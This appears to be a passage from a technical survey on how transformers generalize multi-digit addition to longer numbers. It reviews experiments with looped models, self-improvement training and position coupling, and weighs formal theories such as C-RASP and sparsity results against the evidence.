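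An earlier paper had shown that Hard-ALiBi extends copying to longer strings, so Hou and colleagues hypothesized that it would also extend a procedure made of copying steps. Their hypothesis had more support than most design rationales do, although the earlier result didn't show how far the procedure would extend. The copying does seem to need a suitable encoding, since a similar format had extended addition by only a few digits in Shen's GPT-2 model, which uses absolute positions.

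The method also uses many tokens. In the format above, adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 16,000 tokens, compared with about 300 for the problem and its answer alone.

*The Imitation Game* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model with about 7 billion parameters. Before each step, the model writes out the values it will use, so that they are close by when it uses them. On additions with varying numbers of digits and decimal places, it scored 97.0% on the short problems it had trained on, 92.5% on medium ones and 86.5% on long ones. With index hints, the corresponding scores were 57.0%, 34.5% and 24.0%.

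The comparison is weak evidence about index hints, because a model that gets only 57% of short problems right has not learned the task well enough for a fair test on long ones. But the result shows that a large pretrained model can extend addition to longer numbers by fetching digits explicitly instead of relying on labels.

The longest sums come from a network that is not a transformer. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network to move around a grid containing the addition problem. At each step, it reads one square, writes a symbol and moves to a neighboring square or stays where it is. After training on 225 additions of numbers with at most three digits, it made no errors in tests of up to 2,450 digits, at which point the researchers ran out of computer memory.

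This network needs no position numbers because it reaches each digit by moving to it. But its training examples included every move of a working addition program, including the moves from a digit to its partner. Papazov and colleagues criticize Turing Programs on similar grounds, saying that the transformer merely has to memorize a given algorithm. They see their own task as harder because their network is given the program's actions but not its internal states. In both cases, the model learned to carry out an alignment that people had worked out.

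### Running the same layers more times

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) used no scratchpad and no position encoding. Its model runs the same layers repeatedly, as McLeish's looped models do, but it makes more passes for longer numbers and then outputs all the digits of the answer at once. The researchers specified the number of passes for each training problem, but not what should happen in each pass.

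A transformer that applies the same block repeatedly was trained to add two binary numbers of equal length, written in the usual order. After training on numbers of fewer than 20 digits, it was still nearly perfect on numbers about ten digits longer. An ordinary transformer 20 times as deep as the repeated block failed at that length, so the advantage did not come simply from having many layers.

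The researchers had first written a program that solves the task by repetition. In each pass, it adds every column without carrying and writes the carries in a second row, one place to the left. For 3 + 1 in binary (011 + 001), the first pass gives 010 with carries 010. The second gives 000 with carries 100, and the third gives 100, which is 4, with no carries left. Longer chains of carries need more passes, so a model with a fixed number of layers would run out of layers if the chain were long enough.

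Before the loop handles carrying, the program lines up the two numbers by counting along each one and matching digits in the same position. This gives the right columns only because the task uses numbers of the same length, which makes alignment easier.

If the trained model also counts from the left, it should fail on numbers of different lengths, such as 1101 + 11. This would be simple to test, but the experiments used only numbers of equal length.

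Nobody has shown that the trained model follows the program when it adds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined the same kind of looped model on other tasks, mainly following a chain of relations from one item to another. With each pass, the model's attention moved one token further along the chain, even beyond the trained length.

The looped model kept its place with an internal signal that distinguished relations it had already used from those it had yet to use. When Liang and colleagues overwrote this signal at a position beyond the training range, accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%, and restoring the signal brought it back to 93.8%. A looped model can therefore learn to keep its place without labels in the input.

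On even longer chains, the signal became unreliable and errors accumulated. Liang and colleagues also found that looped models sometimes reach correct answers on long problems without representing every intermediate step. Good accuracy on longer sums is therefore weak evidence that Fan's model adds in the way its designers intended.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes another transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. It generalized perfectly from shallow logical and arithmetic expressions to more deeply nested ones, but its tasks did not include multi-digit addition. Its position encoding uses the parentheses to determine which parts to evaluate next, so the designers supplied the structure of the problem, as with column labels.

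### Practice on slightly longer sums

The best evidence that a transformer can do longer addition without special help comes from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. For addition, they used an ordinary transformer with no position encoding, markers or scratchpad.

The researchers first trained the model on 2 million reversed sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers. They then had it answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits and trained it further on its own answers, without checking them. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers never gave it correct answers longer than those in the first training set.

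Sums in the ordinary digit order were harder. When the model started from 10 digits, its performance collapsed after a few rounds because it was learning from its own mistakes. Many of its wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest one in the same batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, the model was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

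On reversed sums, most wrong digits were off by one, which suggests that the model added the right digits but mishandled a carry. Adding a neighboring digit by mistake would produce errors of many sizes. The model also dropped digits, mostly near the end of the answer, which looks more like an error in tracking position.

The model reached 100 digits one digit at a time rather than in one jump. By the time it faced 100-digit sums, it had trained on its own answers to 99-digit ones, so in each round it had to find columns only one digit beyond the lengths it had trained on. But the number of extra digits it could handle beyond its latest training length grew from round to round, which suggests that its method was becoming more general.

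A model trained through self-improvement therefore doesn't need column labels, but it still has to align the digits, which it apparently learns to do by training on gradually longer problems. The evidence for this comes only from the model's accuracy and errors, because Lee and colleagues did not examine which digits the trained model attends to.

### Learning columns from another task

A model can also practice on longer numbers through a different task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on reversed addition of up to 16 digits together with related tasks of up to 32 digits. They paired addition with subtraction in one case and with two parts of addition in another: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur.

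Models trained only on 16-digit addition failed on longer sums. When models also trained on related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits, the best runs could add numbers of up to about that length, but accuracy stayed low beyond it. Results varied considerably among five random seeds, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training.

As a control, Cai and colleagues replaced the related tasks with one in which the model saw two long numbers and copied the first. This did not improve addition, so experience with long inputs was not enough. The result fits the alignment explanation, because subtraction and column-by-column addition both require matching digits, while copying one number does not.

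However, the control removes the arithmetic as well as the matching, so the model might need practice with either one. The two parts of addition also worked better together than separately, although both involve matching digits, so alignment is probably not the only skill that transfers. A more informative control would require matching without adding. For example, the model could mark the columns where two 32-digit numbers have the same digit. If practicing that task extended addition about as far as practicing subtraction did, that would be good evidence that the missing skill was finding the columns.

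## Do formal theories predict which position schemes will generalize?

Most of the experiments lack advance predictions. A theory could supply them if it identified beforehand which position schemes would work. Several theories of length generalization have appeared since 2024. They explain fairly well why transformers with ordinary position information struggle with plain addition, but where they cover the special schemes, they have mostly explained successes that were already known.

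### A theorem about relative and Abacus positions

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, analyze a model trained to perfect accuracy on sums whose longer number has exactly n digits. Their theory implies that, with absolute position embeddings, the model will fail on longer numbers. In training, the answer digit in column n + 1 can only be a carry and all further columns are empty, so the model learns to add the last n digits of each number and ignore the rest.

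In one unusually precise test of this claim, they trained models on four-digit numbers to give the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, such as 150. On longer numbers, a model that ignores everything beyond the fourth digit from the right leaves out a multiple of 10,000. Since 10,000 leaves a remainder of 100 after division by 150, the answer will be off by 0, 50 or 100, and should be right a third of the time. The model was right 32% to 34% of the time on numbers of five to nine digits. With 201 as the divisor, the same reasoning gives 0% on five- and six-digit numbers and 0.5% on longer ones. The measured accuracies were 0.0% and 0.4–0.5%.

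Leading zeros kept each place value at a fixed position, and the models apparently matched the last four columns correctly but dropped the others. Few other explanations would give these numbers, so they are good evidence about how such models fail, but they are not evidence of misalignment.

For relative and Abacus positions, Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the model will generalize well to longer sums. They base this on translation invariance, meaning that the same addition rule applies to every column. The carry into a column depends on the column to its right, and on columns further right only if that one totals 9. A model trained on n-digit sums should therefore fail on longer ones only when n − 1 columns in a row total 9, which has a probability below 1/10^(n−1).

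The theorem accounts for known results rather than predicting new ones. The paper opens with a list of puzzling results from earlier work, including the success of relative positions on addition, and sets out to explain them. It cites the experiments of Jelassi, McLeish and their colleagues as evidence for the theorem and says "we will not replicate the procedures here". Xu and colleagues ran their own addition experiments only with absolute positions.

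The theorem also predicts better generalization than experiments show. After training on five digits, the chance of failure should be below 1 in 10,000 per column, or about 0.2% for a 20-digit sum, but Jelassi's best relative model got 79% of 20-digit sums wrong. Rotary embeddings are relative too, and Cho's rotary models failed as soon as sums exceeded the training length, unless they used coupled IDs. A likely reason is that the proof indexes digits by place value rather than by position in the text, so it assumes the model can find matching digits. Abacus embeddings encode place value, but ordinary relative encodings don't, because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers.

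### Why plain addition has no C-RASP program

The RASP-L conjecture offered no way to prove that a task lacks a suitable program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* uses C-RASP, a language precise enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program counts how many tokens so far meet some condition, then adds, subtracts and compares the counts. For example, it can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the totals. A version with position information can also check whether a position is even, or read the token a fixed distance back.

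The main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner selects a transformer from those that are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens. The selected transformer must be close to the simplest, as measured by a penalty on properties such as the number of layers, numerical precision and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then from some length onward the selected transformer is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens.

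Addition has no such C-RASP program. If one person had the first half of the input and another had the second half, a C-RASP program for the task would let the first person tell the second everything that matters in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But if the input is split between the two numbers of a sum, the message has to convey every digit of the first number, so its length grows in proportion to the number of digits. Any fixed program will therefore fail once the numbers are long enough.

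The theory covers models with no position encoding and models with learned position embeddings whose position numbering starts from an arbitrary number. Cho and colleagues tested both as controls, in results published a few months before the theory, and both generalized poorly on addition. Models' failure to generalize on plain addition was known long before that.

Better evidence for the theory comes from 17 regular languages, a simple kind of formal language. Earlier work had found that transformers generalized to longer strings in some of these languages but not in others, for no apparent reason. The C-RASP researchers found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. They then trained new models on strings of up to 50 symbols. The models generalized to strings of 150 symbols in the 13 languages with programs, but not in the other four.

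None of this helps with choosing among special position schemes, because the theorem covers only absolute positions and models without position information. Index hints also don't fit easily into the framework, because longer numbers need more markers and a C-RASP program works with a fixed set of tokens. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes later versions of the idealized learner in which the vocabulary can grow, so it may become possible to prove something about hints.

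The guarantee also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs of depth two. For transformers with fixed numerical precision they did find a bound, but it grows exponentially with program size. Their results aren't about digit positions, but they suggest that researchers won't be able to use C-RASP to determine whether training on 20 digits is enough.

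### Sparsity and position coupling

The theory closest to position coupling is in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an idealized attention mechanism generalizes to longer inputs under two main conditions. The next token must depend on a small number of earlier tokens that doesn't grow with the input (sparsity), and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another (locality).

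Addition with a reversed answer is sparse, because each new digit depends on at most five tokens: the two digits being added and the three digits of the column just finished. But it isn't local, because the ones digits of two 100-digit numbers are 101 tokens apart. Position coupling replaces token positions with column IDs, so the five tokens have IDs that differ by at most 1, however long the numbers are. Golowich and colleagues prove that an idealized form of coupling removes the need for the tokens to be close together in the original sequence.

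They describe this as a justification of an existing technique, so it is an after-the-fact explanation. The theorem also doesn't quite cover addition, because its formal definition allows only the relevant tokens to share IDs, whereas in a sum the digits in every column share an ID. And if the idealized mechanism can do a task perfectly, the theorem implies perfect results at all greater lengths, so it does not explain why Cho's models trained on 10 digits failed beyond 70.

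For parity, Golowich and colleagues had models write down running results, either after every bit or only after every second, third or fourth bit. The sparsity theory implies that writing after every bit should generalize best, even though the output is longer, because each result then depends on fewer bits, and the experiments bore this out.

The theory also led to a new scheme, Predictive Position Coupling. In ordinary position coupling, the software must assign each new token's position ID before the model writes the token. This is easy in addition, where the columns come in a fixed order, but impossible when the next relevant position depends on the input. In the new scheme, the model predicts both the next token and its ID, and the software feeds both back in. On a task of following chains of variable assignments, models generalized to three times the training length. Removing either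 the coupled IDs or the written intermediate steps made the results much worse.

Golowich and colleagues didn't try this scheme on addition, where it could help explain why Abacus embeddings generalize to longer numbers than index hints do. A model that predicts its own column IDs has to keep track of the labels, as it does with index hints, but doesn't need the extra tokens. If it also failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training, the difficulty would probably be keeping track of the labels. If it generalized as far as models with Abacus embeddings, the extra tokens would more likely explain why models with index hints don't.

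### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran the broadest test of these theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They used seven theories to classify 19 tasks as easy or hard for transformers, supplying new proofs where the literature had no answer. They then ran three experiments. Two tested small models, one on inputs of the same length as in training and the other on inputs up to eight times longer. The third tested five pretrained language models without extended reasoning.

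The table shows how many classifications each experiment confirmed. For comparison, the last row gives the score for simply calling every task hard.

| Theory | A task is easy if... | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | a program can do it by counting tokens | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | it needs only the order of events, with no counting | 15 | 10 | 11 |
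| AC⁰ | shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | little information must pass from earlier tokens to later ones | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | shallow circuits that can also compare totals can do it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | many small machines can do it in a few rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | changing one input bit seldom changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
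| (Every task hard) | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

On longer inputs, the theories' "hard" classifications were right more often (27 of 34) than their "easy" ones (33 of 68). This is partly because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. Another reason, according to Altabaa and colleagues, is that an "easy" classification often rests on a hand-built network, which training may never find, or only on the absence of a proof that the task is impossible. Only C-RASP and Sensitivity did better than the blanket guess on longer inputs. Sensitivity applied to just six of those tasks and got five right, while the blanket guess got two of the six. No theory beat the blanket guess on the pretrained models.

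One of the tasks was binary addition. C-RASP, Star-free and BAPO classified it as hard, while the other four theories classified it as easy. It was hard in all three experiments. In the version used for this comparison, the two numbers were written one after the other and the model wrote the answer from the most significant bit, so it had to align distant digits and work out the carries in advance.

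However, the theories addressed a slightly different task, checking whether a proposed sum is correct. This difference matters most for Sensitivity, because almost every random proposed sum is wrong and stays wrong when one bit changes. The task therefore counts as easy under that theory for a reason that has little to do with adding.

Altabaa and colleagues trained models to handle longer inputs, using nine options for position encoding that included rotary embeddings and no encoding. The choice made a large difference, but none of the nine options was best on every task. Sinusoidal encodings generalized when the task was to look up an item by its number, and relative encodings when it was to find what followed the last occurrence of a token. Only models without position encoding generalized on matching brackets of unlimited depth. The paper concludes that current theory doesn't account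 for these effects.

All nine encodings were general-purpose, so the study didn't test Abacus embeddings, position coupling or index hints. Its classifications couldn't have distinguished between position schemes anyway, because each theory gives only one classification per task. Models with column IDs can add numbers of over 100 digits and models with ordinary positions can't, so a single classification for addition must be wrong for one of these two kinds of model.

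C-RASP's one wrong "hard" classification on longer inputs was for the task of finding the most recent earlier copy of a token and reading what comes next. Some small models learned this task and generalized to longer inputs. This also matters for index hints, which rely on a similar lookup. The study used the basic form of C-RASP, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* shows that adding local position information allows some lookups of this kind.

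### A separate prediction for each encoding

In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) make predictions about particular encodings. Before training any transformer, they fit a single attention head to attend to the right position on short inputs. They then extend it to longer inputs and calculate the share of new positions at which it still attends correctly. With rotary embeddings, the share is 1 for attending to the previous token but 0 for copying a string, because in copying the distance to the right token grows with the string's length.

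Across 2,625 measurements of trained models, this score perfectly separated the combinations of encoding and task that generalized from those that didn't. However, Han and colleagues say that it predicts no better than the known rules of thumb it was meant to explain. Their main theorem also excludes addition, because it covers only heads whose attention depends solely on position.

The theorem still has a testable implication for digits. A relative head that uses only position can't keep finding matching digits if the distance between them grows as the numbers get longer. Column IDs make that distance fixed, so the same head should keep working if it receives them instead of token positions. Cho and colleagues' rotary models behaved roughly this way, but they had 12 layers, and the result came out two years before the theorem.

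### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

Most of these theories concern whether some setting of a transformer's weights would do the task. Cho's one-layer theorem, for example, shows that weights for adding enormous numbers exist. Training may not produce those weights, because other solutions usually fit the training data too. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding the whole numbers and adding only their last four digits both fit the four-digit training sums perfectly, and the models learned to add only the last four digits.

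A small transformer sometimes fails to learn a task even though it can clearly represent a solution. In one of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, the model received a list of links between points and had to say whether a particular link was on it. Small models failed to learn this when training scored only the final answer. When the researchers put the question first and also scored a yes-or-no answer after every link, models of nearly every size learned the task, and one version generalized to lists eight times longer than those in training.

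A theory can also correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. C-RASP classifies parity as hard because no C-RASP program can compute it at every length. But Altabaa and colleagues found that their models could barely fit the training data for eight-bit strings, which have only 256 possible inputs. This suggests that training went wrong long before the limits of representation mattered. On addition, accuracy rose with more training data and varied widely between random seeds, which again points to a problem with learning. C-RASP's correct classification of addition is therefore weak evidence for its explanation.

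C-RASP partly accounts for learning, because its idealized learner prefers simple solutions. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in principle represent every task in one earlier set of experiments but generalized on only some of those tasks, which is consistent with C-RASP. Real training is less predictable than the idealized learner, though. Yongchao Zhou's ten models could all represent the same solutions, but differences in their random initial weights alone made their accuracy on long sums vary widely.
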